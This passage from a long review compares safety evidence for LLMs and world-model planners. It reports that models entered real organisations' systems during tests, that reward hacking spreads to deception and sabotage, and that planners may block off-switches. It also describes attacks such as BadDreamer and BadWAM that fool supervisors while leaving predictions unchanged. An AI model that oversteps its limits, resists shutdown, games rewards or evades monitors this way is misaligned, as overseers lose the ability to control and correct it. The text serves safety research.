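But the formula may also attribute the flaws that matter to item difficulty. Jo and colleagues treat every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a difficult item. A misconception that LLMs had all absorbed from the same internet text would also count as difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence.

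The measured similarity between models also depends on which other models are in the analysis. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the formula treated whatever was hard for them as hard in general. Their similarity appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

They found the same effect with much simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They first compared 40 random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and found little sign that the forests were alike. The similarity became apparent only after they added other kinds of program, including small neural networks, and some artificial models that made mistakes at random. A study that includes only LLMs could therefore miss a flaw that all LLMs have.

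Jo and colleagues conclude that the larger and more varied group of LLMs shows some real monoculture, because the models cluster by origin rather than by subject. They cannot tell whether the models in the smaller group are independent or so alike that the test fails.

The reason safeguards fail together makes little difference when estimating how often they all fail, but it matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose five LLMs inspect a computer program for a hidden back door and all five miss it. The back door may have been unusually well hidden, or the models may have had the same blind spot. A second paradigm could help if the back door is hard only for LLMs to see, but not if it is hard for any system.

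### A shared estimate of the danger

Models can also converge on questions that have no known answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 LLMs from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

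The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models' answers. Each model's figure is the average of five answers, while each researcher answered once, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. Models released from March 2026 onwards agreed more closely than older ones. In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the cause.

Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements. The models had probably been trained on the same surveys and articles, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The study cannot show that the models are wrong, since nobody knows the true probability, but if it were 1% or 40%, nearly all of them would be wrong in the same direction. A government that consulted a dozen LLMs about a new danger might take their agreement as strong evidence, even though their answers all drew on the same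 text.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for a typical expensive one, so the models have not all simply memorised the same number. The higher estimates may reflect greater capability or differences in how companies train their more expensive models.

### Variety over repeated rounds of training

Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI, and future models will train on it. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to lose rare information and get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models resists collapse better than a single model.

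The researchers made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among them. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it again, and trained the copies on it, for ten rounds in total. After each round, they measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error that LLM training lowers. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

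More diversity did not always help. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had all the real text to learn from, but it then deteriorated quickly. Groups of 16 began badly because each model had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved over time. Groups of four had the best average performance over ten rounds. With models nearly three times as large, groups of 16 did best over the same period. When a tenth of the training text in each round was real, the gaps between groups narrowed but the pattern was similar.

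This design changes two things at once, because models in a larger group also train on less text. Once most of the text is poor, training on less of it may itself be an advantage. Hodel and West ran further tests and concluded that neither the amount of text nor the number of models alone could explain the results.

The study measured diversity by the effective number of models, which equals the number of models in the group when their shares are equal. This measure includes Stirling's variety and balance but leaves out disparity. Two additional experiments suggest that disparity also matters. Adding more similar models did not prevent collapse, and combining two model families worked better than using two models from the same family.

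The experiment provides little direct evidence about catastrophic risk. Its models had at most a few hundred million parameters, while the largest current LLMs probably have around a trillion or more, and their errors in predicting Wikipedia text were harmless. The experiment is more relevant to how models come to share flaws. If every company trains on text written by other companies' models, the models could lose the same knowledge, and variety among them might slow this.

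### Agents with different values

A team led by Hector Zenil makes a stronger claim for variety in a *PNAS Nexus* paper, described in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026). The team argues that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently powerful AI will do what people want. It instead proposes "agentic neurodivergence", an ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values that keep one another in check, which is a version of the earlier idea of mutual checks.

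The argument that perfect control is impossible could be right even if the experiment on mutual influence is wrong, and vice versa. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Zenil co-wrote, bases the impossibility argument on Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A classic proof shows the kind of limit involved. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it will do harm. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does harm exactly when the checker classifies it as safe. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

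The proof rules out a method that works for every possible program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. Engineers already prove things about particular programs, and they can restrict a design until it can be checked. A lack of certainty also doesn't imply a high risk, since nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand. Nor does the argument give a reason to prefer many AIs to one. A group of AIs running on computers is a very large computation, so if the limit prevents guarantees for one powerful AI, it also prevents them for the group.

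The researchers told LLMs to play different roles. Some prioritized human welfare, some prioritized the environment, and some had no particular values. The researchers then asked ethically provocative questions and tried to push the models toward extreme positions. According to King's College London, commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but this resistance would also make them harder to correct if they were already on the wrong course. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers take as a sign of a more resilient ecosystem.

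These results probably don't support the conclusion. If other models can easily talk a model out of a harmful position, they can also talk it into one. The experiment also measured what models said in a debate, not whether they could stop one another from acting. A wide range of opinions would do little to stop an AI that was breaking into a power grid. The different values also came from instructions, so a hidden flaw in one of the underlying models could affect every role it played.

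The finding about commercial models could even be evidence that diversity increases risk. If a single dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, it is better for every system to resist bad influence, and a more varied ecosystem with some easily influenced members would be riskier. The experiment also suggests that a company that trains a model to ignore pressure should make sure the model still accepts legitimate correction from the people responsible for it.

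### From models to paradigms

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. This suggests that models from rival companies may overstep limits in similar ways. But the companies may have used the same contractors or similar test set-ups, in which case the shared flaw could lie in the tests rather than the models.

Even if the models share a flaw, this evidence doesn't show whether a different paradigm would avoid it. The closest evidence is a small comparison by Goel and colleagues that includes Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A transformer refers back to earlier tokens as it processes text, while Mamba keeps a running summary. The researchers compared Falcon models of both kinds with transformers from two other families, Llama and Mistral. Some were base models, and others had further training to follow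 instructions.

| Models compared | Similarity (κ) of base models | Similarity (κ) of instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral transformer | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Architecture may still have some effect, since the Falcon transformer was more than twice as similar to the Llama and Mistral models as Falcon Mamba was. However, this comparison covers only one family of models, and a difference in accuracy between the two Falcon designs could explain part of the gap. Both are also language models trained to predict text, so they are much more alike than an LLM and a world-model planner.

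A better experiment would give LLM agents and world-model planners the same job, such as controlling a simulated warehouse robot. The hazards could include a person stepping out from behind a shelf and an unlabelled leaking container. Multiple-choice questions would not work because a planner built to control a robot cannot answer them. Researchers would need perhaps five agents of each kind, from different teams and with similar overall success rates. People who had not worked on any of the systems would write the test situations, to avoid favouring one design.

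Each system would face the same 10,000 situations, and the researchers would record every serious accident. For systems i and j, let f_i and f_j be the shares of situations in which each fails, and f_ij the share in which both do. The ratio

f_ij/(f_i f_j)

is 1 if the systems fail independently and higher if they tend to fail together. The researchers would compare the average ratio for two LLM agents, for two planners, and for one of each.

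Suppose every system is tested in the same 10,000 situations and fails in 10% of them. If failures were independent, any two systems would be expected to fail together in 100 situations. Suppose instead that two LLM agents typically fail together in 400, and so do two planners, but an LLM agent and a planner fail together in only 150. Then a second paradigm adds protection that more LLMs would not. If the mixed pairs also fail together in 400, it adds no more protection than another LLM would. The situations would have to be difficult, because if each system failed in only 0.1% of them, two systems with independent failures would be expected to fail together only about once in 100 repetitions of the whole test.

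Differences in training data could produce the same result as differences in design. To separate the two, researchers could train some agents of each kind on the same recordings and others on different ones. They could also add a conventional robot controller with hand-written rules. Jo and colleagues' results suggest that this would help distinguish situations that are hard for any system from those that are hard only for deep-learning systems.

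The same agents could then check one another's plans. A planner would search for a plan that gets past a checker, first with another planner as the checker and then with an LLM. Researchers would count the harmful plans each checker approved and track how that number grew as the search became more thorough. If a long search got harmful plans past both checkers equally often, a second paradigm would offer little protection against a system looking for a way around it, even if planners and LLMs had very different accidents.

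## Safety tests of world models

LeCun's case for planners depends on a world model predicting harm before the system acts. Researchers have tested how reliable such predictions are, mostly on simulated machines and robots, and recently on language models that predict what a computer command will do. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works by Wang and colleagues, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe. Errors can enter before or after the prediction, and a planner may act on the few predictions that are wrong.

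### One error in six stages

Wang and colleagues divide a system that relies on a world model into six stages. Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for an aisle where someone has left a trolley.

1. Data and observations: the robot's camera sees the trolley, and then a shelf blocks the view.
2. State and memory: the robot's internal state should keep the trolley's position, but loses it.
3. Dynamics and imagination: the world model predicts that the robot can drive down the aisle without hitting anything, which would be true if the internal state were right.
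4. Evaluation and planning: the planner chooses the aisle because it is the shortest route with no predicted collision.
5. Action and control: the robot sets off, and an emergency brake stops it just short of the trolley.
6. Feedback and update: the log pairs the planner's command to drive on with the outcome, an undamaged robot. If engineers train the world model on this log, it learns that driving on was harmless.

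Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something important for safety went wrong, which here is memory. A stricter guardrail objective would not have helped, because the planner had no information about the trolley. If the robot had crashed, nobody could have told from a log of the crash alone whether to repair the memory, the world model or the brakes.

Many errors do no harm. If the world model gets the colour of the shelf wrong, the robot takes the same route. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a comparison that matters for safety, such as which plan is safest or whether a plan is allowed at all. Let G(M, z, A) stand for all such comparisons among a set of plans A, when model M starts from internal state z. For a reference model M and an altered model M′,

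DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise.

A model's average accuracy may be a poor guide to the quality of decisions made with it. In an experiment the survey describes, Lambert and colleagues took a model used to balance a pole on a moving cart and searched for changes to its last layer that would worsen control without making its predictions of recorded data less accurate. They found some that made control much worse.

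### How a planner finds its model's mistakes

Suppose a planner compares 100 routes that would each take 60 seconds. The world model predicts 60 seconds for 99 of them but 50 for the other, because that route passes through a door that was open in all the model's training data and is now closed. The model's average error is a tenth of a second, but the planner picks the route with the ten-second error because it looks fastest. If the model instead underestimated the risk of hitting someone on one route, a planner trying to minimize that risk would pick that route.

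Researchers call this model exploitation. It is the general form of Byrnes's objection that a search selects plans that look good because of an error, and it gets worse as the search grows.

One defence, used by a method called MOPO, is to penalise plans whose outcomes are uncertain. Engineers can estimate the uncertainty by training several world models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Suppose the predictions differ by eight seconds for the route through the door and by one second for the other routes, and the planner adds twice the difference to each predicted time. The door route then rises from 50 to 66 seconds and the others from 60 to 62, so the planner avoids the door.

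The defence fails if the models are wrong in the same way. If they all learned from recordings in which the door was open, they may all predict 50 seconds, in which case the penalty disappears. Wang and colleagues cite work in which unreliable uncertainty estimates made a system perform worse. Several world models trained on the same data are therefore a weak safeguard, as are several LLMs with the same misconception.

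### Tests on robots and in simulations

The clearest success for a defence of the kind LeCun proposes is *SafeDreamer* (2023). It gives a simulated robot a reward for its task and a separate cost for unsafe events, and the robot uses a world model to plan with both. If J_r is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and d the permitted cost, the aim is to

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d.

SafeDreamer uses a Lagrangian method, which turns this limit into a penalty and raises the penalty's weight whenever the agent exceeds the limit. For the robot with the tea, doubling the guardrail's weight would raise the penalty for the short route from 3 to 6. That is more than the 5 that the detour adds, so the robot would take the detour.

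In Safety-Gymnasium's simulated control tasks, SafeDreamer committed almost no safety violations by the end of training, using only camera images. Its developers believed it was the first algorithm to do this. So a planner can learn to obey a safety constraint when engineers can measure the hazard. However, SafeDreamer learned the tasks separately and committed many violations while learning each one, which would matter more for a real robot working near people.

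A limit on expected cost also permits rare disasters. If the limit is 0.1 per journey, a robot could have an accident with a cost of 1,000 once in every 10,000 journeys and still comply. A few hundred test journeys would probably not include such an accident.

World models have also been used to detect unexpected conditions. Domberg and Schildbach, whose work the survey covers, compared a world model's predictions with what then happened and treated a large difference as a warning. This method detected changed dynamics in simulation and unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, but they did not show that the warning came early enough for the quadcopter to recover.

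Attackers can also make a world model fail to predict a particular hazard. In an attack called BadDreamer, researchers added a rider to the early part of driving videos but left the later part unchanged, so the rider vanished partway through. A model trained on these videos left visible riders out of its forecasts. When the researchers used this model to train a system that plans a car's path, the planned path did not avoid the rider. They did not test the path in a moving vehicle, real or simulated.

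### Predicting what a computer will do

Some world models predict text. An LLM agent that types commands into a computer's terminal could use such a model to predict what a command would do before running it. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a clean-up script is meant to delete the contents of a folder called "bin" inside the project's workspace. The world model's prediction assumes that a setting on the computer gives the workspace's location. On the real machine that setting is empty, so the script deletes the contents of the system's own "bin" folder, which holds essential programs.

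Imgrund and colleagues built a benchmark of 700 short scripts to measure how often such predictions fail, with 100 scripts for each of seven kinds of difficulty. They wrote general descriptions, such as a script that computes a Fibonacci number, and combined them with variations, such as a computation that should take a few minutes. They then had a free language model write the scripts, to imitate an attacker with little money, and replaced any script that had a syntax error or needed unavailable software.

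The researchers tested Qwen-AgentWorld, with 35 billion parameters, and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), with 32 billion, the only specialised text-based world models they knew of that were available to the public. Each model had to predict a script's output and its exit code, a number that indicates whether the script succeeded. They then ran the script in an isolated environment with a limit of 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. A prediction generally counted as correct only if it matched the result exactly.

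| What makes the script hard to predict | Correct output, Qwen-AgentWorld | Correct output, CWM |
|---|---|---|
| Code that looks like a familiar program but differs from it | 91% | 31% |
| Instructions to the model hidden in the script | 96% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 48% | 31% |
| Chance, or the order in which processes finish | 31% | 9% |
| Details of particular software versions | 41% | 9% |
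| Networks, devices or the current time | 5% | 11% |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% |
| All scripts | 48% | 23% |

Imgrund and colleagues report failure rates of up to 95%. The 95% figure matches Qwen-AgentWorld's result on scripts that depend on networks, devices or the time, where it predicted only 5% of outputs correctly. It still predicted the right exit code for 87% of these scripts, and some wrong outputs are harmless, such as a clock time that is off by a second. The researchers tested the models without an agent that acted on the predictions, so the 95% figure does not measure how often attacks on an agent succeed. They knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model.

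Both models mostly predicted that scripts would succeed, which is more worrying for safety because it makes them least useful for checking the scripts that an agent should not run. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right exit code for 97% of the scripts that finished normally, but for only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. The figures for CWM were 88% and 1%. In a further test with a one-hour limit, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases.

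Some of these failures would affect any predictor. No program can work out the running time of every other program, for much the same reason that no program can perfectly detect harmful programs. A model also cannot determine whether a network connection exists if its input lacks that information. In one test, both models predicted an active network connection on a machine that had none. A system built on a different paradigm would need the same missing information, so many of the same cases would be hard for it too.

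Both models are also language models trained to simulate a computer, so they belong to the dominant paradigm even though they do the job of a world model. Their mistakes therefore show the danger of trusting a learned prediction, but are weak evidence of how JEPA would fail. Unlike ordinary LLMs, Qwen-AgentWorld was little affected by misleading code and hidden instructions, which surprised the researchers. Training a model to predict consequences may make it less likely to follow instructions it finds in the data, although CWM did much worse.

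### Predictions as a guardrail for LLM agents

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how predictions enter an agent's decisions, whether they are reliable, and whether the agent uses what they contain, since even a correct warning is useless if the agent ignores it.

The first stage compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no outside predictions. In the second, it could ask a world model about an action and was free to follow or ignore the answer. In the third, the system checked actions before they took effect, blocked any that seemed too risky, and required the agent to propose a replacement. By default, the world model was the same LLM as the agent, in a different role. The table gives scores out of 100 for digital office tasks. The safety score falls when the agent uses tools, files or information it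 should not.

| LLM | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional predictions | Safety, compulsory checks | Task completion, no predictions | Task completion, compulsory checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

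Compulsory checks raised the safety score of all four models in the office tasks, though three of them completed less work. In simulated household tasks, the checks helped only Gemini, whose rate of confirmed safe success rose from 20.4% to 33.0%. The rate fell slightly for Qwen and GPT, and from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. With the checks, the models used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks.

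Optional predictions had little effect because the agents often did not ask for them. They consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of the office tasks and in at most 16% of the household tasks. When they consulted it in an office task, they usually changed their next action, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%. Sometimes an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed without further checks.

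The predictions were also unreliable, particularly for later steps. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict which actions in recorded tasks would break a safety rule. Accuracy was a poor measure of the models' usefulness because most actions are harmless. If five actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time but misses every danger. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting beyond the next action, even when their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Early warnings are the most useful ones for a guardrail because an agent can usually still change course when the danger is several steps away.

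In the third stage, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback that a Qwen agent received from the compulsory checks. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as evidence that agents do not properly use the content of predictions. But the system still blocked actions according to the original verdicts, so the predictions could protect the agent even though it could not read the reasons.

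Reversing the verdicts gave the highest safety score, 90.1, but reduced task completion to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. A safety score therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of useful work, including in any comparison of LLM agents with world-model planners.

The researchers also replaced the predictions with the results of running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with the predictions, so better predictions of single actions would probably not have removed the remaining violations. Some harm may arise only from a series of actions that each pass the check. For instance, saving a customer list to a folder and publishing that folder could each be harmless alone, but together they would make the list public.

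Using a predictor from another company did not improve a Qwen agent's safety more than using Qwen itself. Compulsory checks raised the agent's safety score by 8.3 points when it was its own predictor, 2.7 points with a Gemini predictor and 3.7 points with a DeepSeek predictor. However, the predictors may have differed in skill as well as in their blind spots. The results also vary between runs, since the same agent without predictions scored between 76.8 and 78.8 in the three comparisons. All three predictors were LLMs, so the comparison did not test a predictor from another paradigm.

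### Predictors and checkers that share a blind spot

A company might combine the two paradigms by having an LLM propose actions and a world model check them. This could reduce risk if the parts fail in different situations. Wang and colleagues warn that the parts of hybrid systems often share data or internal representations, which can make prediction and checking fail together.

Suppose a robot's planner and safety checker both use the same encoder's representation of camera images. If the encoder leaves out a glass door, neither can detect it. Making the checker larger or its rule stricter would not help. Separate encoders could also both leave out the door if engineers trained them on videos with hardly any glass doors.

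Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner overlooks a hazard in 1% of situations and an independent checker misses a tenth of those hazards. The robot then acts on a dangerous plan in 0.1% of situations. If instead the two share an encoder that causes half of the planner's oversights, the checker misses all of that half and a tenth of the rest, which raises the rate to 0.55%. Even if the checker made no mistakes of its own, the rate would still be 0.5%.

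To keep the checker from failing along with the planner, engineers can give it its own sensor, such as a laser scanner beside the planner's camera, and train it on data from another source. They can also give it direct control of the brakes, so that it can stop the robot without the planner's software. These measures may matter more than whether the checker belongs to a different paradigm, because an LLM and a world model that receive the same faulty camera image will both start with the same wrong information.

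Sharing parameters can also let an attacker change a system's actions without changing its predictions much. The BadWAM attack altered the images given to models that produce a predicted future and an action together. Using 17 queries each time a model made a new plan, it changed the model's actions but left its predicted futures almost the same. A supervisor who looked only at the predicted futures would have had little reason to intervene. LeCun's kind of planner ties actions more closely to predictions because it chooses actions by their predicted outcomes, but a supervisor would still need to confirm that the robot carries out the plan it displays.

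### Deception, shutdown and dangerous capabilities

The survey by Wang and colleagues doesn't describe any tests of whether a general world-model planner deceives people, resists being switched off or has capabilities that could enable a catastrophe. Most of the world models it covers control simulated machines, robots or vehicles, and many are probably too limited for such tests to tell us much. The results on collisions and safety violations therefore can't show whether a powerful planner would be safer than a powerful LLM agent.

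Researchers could begin to test Byrnes's prediction about shutdown with a simple planner in a simulated warehouse that has an off switch. They would train the world model on episodes in which pressing the switch stops the robot before it finishes its task, then count how often the planner chose a route that blocked a person's way to the switch. In half the trials the switch would do nothing, to check whether the planner chose routes through that part of the floor for other reasons. If the planner blocked the working switch more often than the disabled one, and the difference grew as it planned further ahead, the results would support Byrnes's argument.

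Deception would be harder to test, because a planner that only moves a robot makes no statements that could be false. Researchers would need a planner that also chooses what to report to a supervisor. They could then check whether it hides a broken item when an honest report would end its task. Dangerous-capability evaluations would also need new designs, since those for LLMs often consist of written questions or computer tasks.

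## Which approaches safety research has studied

Safety researchers have tended to study the systems that most other AI researchers were already building, and to start some years later. The lack of tests for deception or dangerous capabilities in world-model planners fits this older pattern. The best evidence for the pattern is a count by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues of the kinds of AI covered in the safety literature, but their data end in 2017, and more recent counts classify papers differently.

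### Five years behind

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues collected about 111,000 documents, dated 1970 to 2017, from AI Topics, an archive of research papers, news and blog posts kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 11,000 were research papers, and most of the rest were media articles.

The researchers drew up 14 categories of technique, such as neural networks and planning, and ten of artefact, such as agents and dialoguers. They matched papers to each category by looking for typical terms in the title, abstract or tags. A paper with "perceptron" counted towards neural networks, and one with "object recognition" counted towards estimators. They used another list of over 100 terms to find the documents about safety, which included about 1,500 research papers. They then grouped the safety terms into 22 issues, including interpretability, malicious use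 and whether people can interrupt a system.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then compared each category's share of all research papers with its share of safety papers over time. Knowledge representation and reasoning, the technique behind expert systems, peaked in the mid-1980s in AI research as a whole but in the early 1990s in safety papers. Agents became prominent in the late 1990s and peaked in safety papers in the early 2000s. The researchers estimate that safety papers lag by roughly five years. They conclude that safety researchers react to whatever has become dominant and neglect the rest, whereas engineers in other fields more often consider safety from the start.

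Safety research also concentrated more on the leading approach than AI research as a whole did. "Extractors", the artefact category that includes expert systems, made up about half of AI research at their peak in the late 1980s, but over 75% of safety research in the early 1990s.

The researchers also counted which safety issues appeared with which techniques in papers from 2010 onwards. Adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a system, appeared only with neural networks. Few safety papers covered evolutionary or Bayesian methods. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning had no link to safe exploration, the problem of how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage.

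Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that the safety of reinforcement learning needs more study, though they allow that AI Topics may omit the journals and conferences that publish such work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers found by November 2023. Safe reinforcement learning was one of the four main clusters of terms, along with supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and the effects of AI on people and society. Much of the work on reinforcement learning concerns keeping an agent within limits while it acts in an uncertain environment. Designers of world-model planners face the same problem, so they can draw on research that predates the enthusiasm for LLMs.

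The five-year delay is also a rough figure. Keyword matching misclassifies some papers, since "alignment" can refer to an AI's values or to lining up two images. The 1,500 safety papers average only about 31 a year, so a few papers could shift a peak. Expert systems were the main use of knowledge representation, so the peaks for those two topics are not independent. The estimate may rest on only two waves of AI research, one around expert systems and one around agents.

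### Counts from the years of LLMs

Silva and Oduro (2026) made a newer count in *Whose Safety?* to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They analysed 69,290 papers with usable abstracts that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics had accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers.

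The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The steepest relative rise, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, came within about two years of ChatGPT's release but four years after GPT-3 had shown what a large language model could do. Whether safety researchers were quicker this time depends on whether the LLM era is dated from GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

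| Topic | What researchers do | Safety papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find out how it can be made to misbehave | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people want | 398 | 18.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of agents | 37 | 1.7% |
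| Scheming and deception | Study whether models pursue hidden aims | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could enable great harm | 11 | 0.5% |

The count sorts papers by topic, not paradigm, so it doesn't give the share that studied LLMs. But Silva and Oduro connect a change in topics to the rise of LLMs. Between 2020 and 2025, work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, while work on attacking, constraining and testing them rose from 18% to 60%.

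Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the field's papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. It is the most theoretical of the topics and probably the one that depends least on how engineers build a system. Its share fell because the field became 38 times as large while the number of agent foundations papers barely changed, from six to about eight.

The definition of safety also affects what the count can show about other paradigms. Silva and Oduro counted robustness as safety when the system was an LLM, but as reliability when it was a narrow vision model. Their language model classified some papers on cautious reinforcement learning as general machine learning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety, Silva and Oduro's first screening classified only 27%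 as safety.

The count may miss some work on safe planners, because none of the ten conferences specialises in robotics, where researchers might publish it. It also leaves out company reports, which contain many of the evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so the figure of 11 papers understates the amount of work on those evaluations.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count by technique and artefact since LLMs became dominant. The nearest substitute is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated collection of published lists of AI risks. Of the 74 documents in the March 2026 version, 27 do not define the type of AI they cover, 13 are about LLMs, ten about generative AI and eight about general-purpose AI. The repository does not list world models as a type, although a few documents cover related categories such as embodied AI. The 27 documents without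 a stated type might apply to any system, or might implicitly be about chatbots.

### What would carry over from LLMs

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rests on five assumptions, including that the current paradigm will continue. If progress within that paradigm stalls, the plan becomes less relevant, but much of the danger it addresses also diminishes. If a different paradigm takes over, many of the plan's measures will, according to the plan, "no longer be appropriate".

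However, the plan defines the current paradigm broadly, as systems that use growing amounts of data and computing power for learning and search. This covers AlphaGo as well as LLMs, and arguably LeCun's planner, which learns a world model and searches for actions. More of the plan might therefore still apply after a switch from LLMs to planners than after a switch to systems that do not learn from data.

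If the first AI capable of taking over is not an LLM, but engineers can still train it to do particular tasks, some methods from today's LLM research would help more than others.

**Behavioural tests** should carry over most easily, because they require only a situation and a record of what the system does. Much of the software that runs these tests and searches the records for suspicious behaviour would need little change. For instance, if a planner could use a computer, researchers could leave a confidential file within reach and see whether the planner opened it.

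A test result may not mean the same thing for a system with a different design, though. For example, a questionnaire might reliably identify LLMs that flatter their users because LLMs that flatter in the questionnaire also flatter in real conversations. A different kind of system might do one without the other, so researchers would have to check again that the score predicts behaviour. A new kind of system might also be better at recognising when it is being tested.

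**Interpretability** matters a great deal here because it is the largest topic in safety research. Many of its methods try to explain a network's internal state as a combination of a few active components. Let h be the list of numbers at one point inside the network. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to approximate it as

h ≈ f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + … + f_md_m,

where each d_i is a fixed direction and each f_i is the strength of that component for the current input. Training lowers

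‖h − Σ_i f_id_i‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|.

The first part penalises an inaccurate approximation, and the second penalises using many components at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then collect the inputs that activate a component most strongly and work out what they have in common. The inputs might all be passages about money for an LLM, or clips of falling objects for a world model trained on video.

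These formulas don't refer to language. Any general system probably needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task, which is a reason to expect that a few components will be enough in other designs too. Some researchers also expect networks that learn about the same world to develop similar representations. If they do, engineers might train a translator that turns a world model's internal state into one an LLM can describe in English.

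That expectation may fail for systems as different as an LLM and a JEPA. A translator might also give a familiar name to an unfamiliar concept, and the person reading the translation would have no way to notice. In a planner, the world model could be accurate while the search exploits an error in the module that scores plans. Interpretability researchers would therefore have to study that module as well, including how it behaves when a search optimizes against its scores.

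In **training experiments**, researchers deliberately give a model a flaw in order to study it. In one kind, a team trains an LLM to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In another, researchers let an LLM earn rewards by cheating, known as reward hacking, and observe what else changes in its behaviour. They could do the same with a planner, for example by scoring a warehouse robot on how tidy the shelves look to a camera, then checking whether it turns the camera towards the tidiest shelf.

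The questions studied in LLM safety research would carry over to other kinds of AI better than the answers would. According to the blog post *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025), Anthropic found that steps to reduce reward hacking in LLMs also reduced deception and sabotage. Vie McCoy of OpenAI took this as evidence that alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, can be solved. The blogger found the result hopeful but was less optimistic than McCoy.

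LLMs are trained on many stories in which people who cheat also lie, so learning to cheat may lead an LLM to behave like such a person in other ways. A planner trained on video and robot commands has not learned from these stories. Its cheating might stay confined to the camera, or it might spread in ways that experiments on LLMs would not predict.

Alignment training could partly carry over from LLMs to planners, because people's ratings can train a planner's cost module much as they now train LLMs. But some recent methods teach an LLM to admit its mistakes at the end of a conversation, and a planner would need some way to report its mistakes for these methods to apply.

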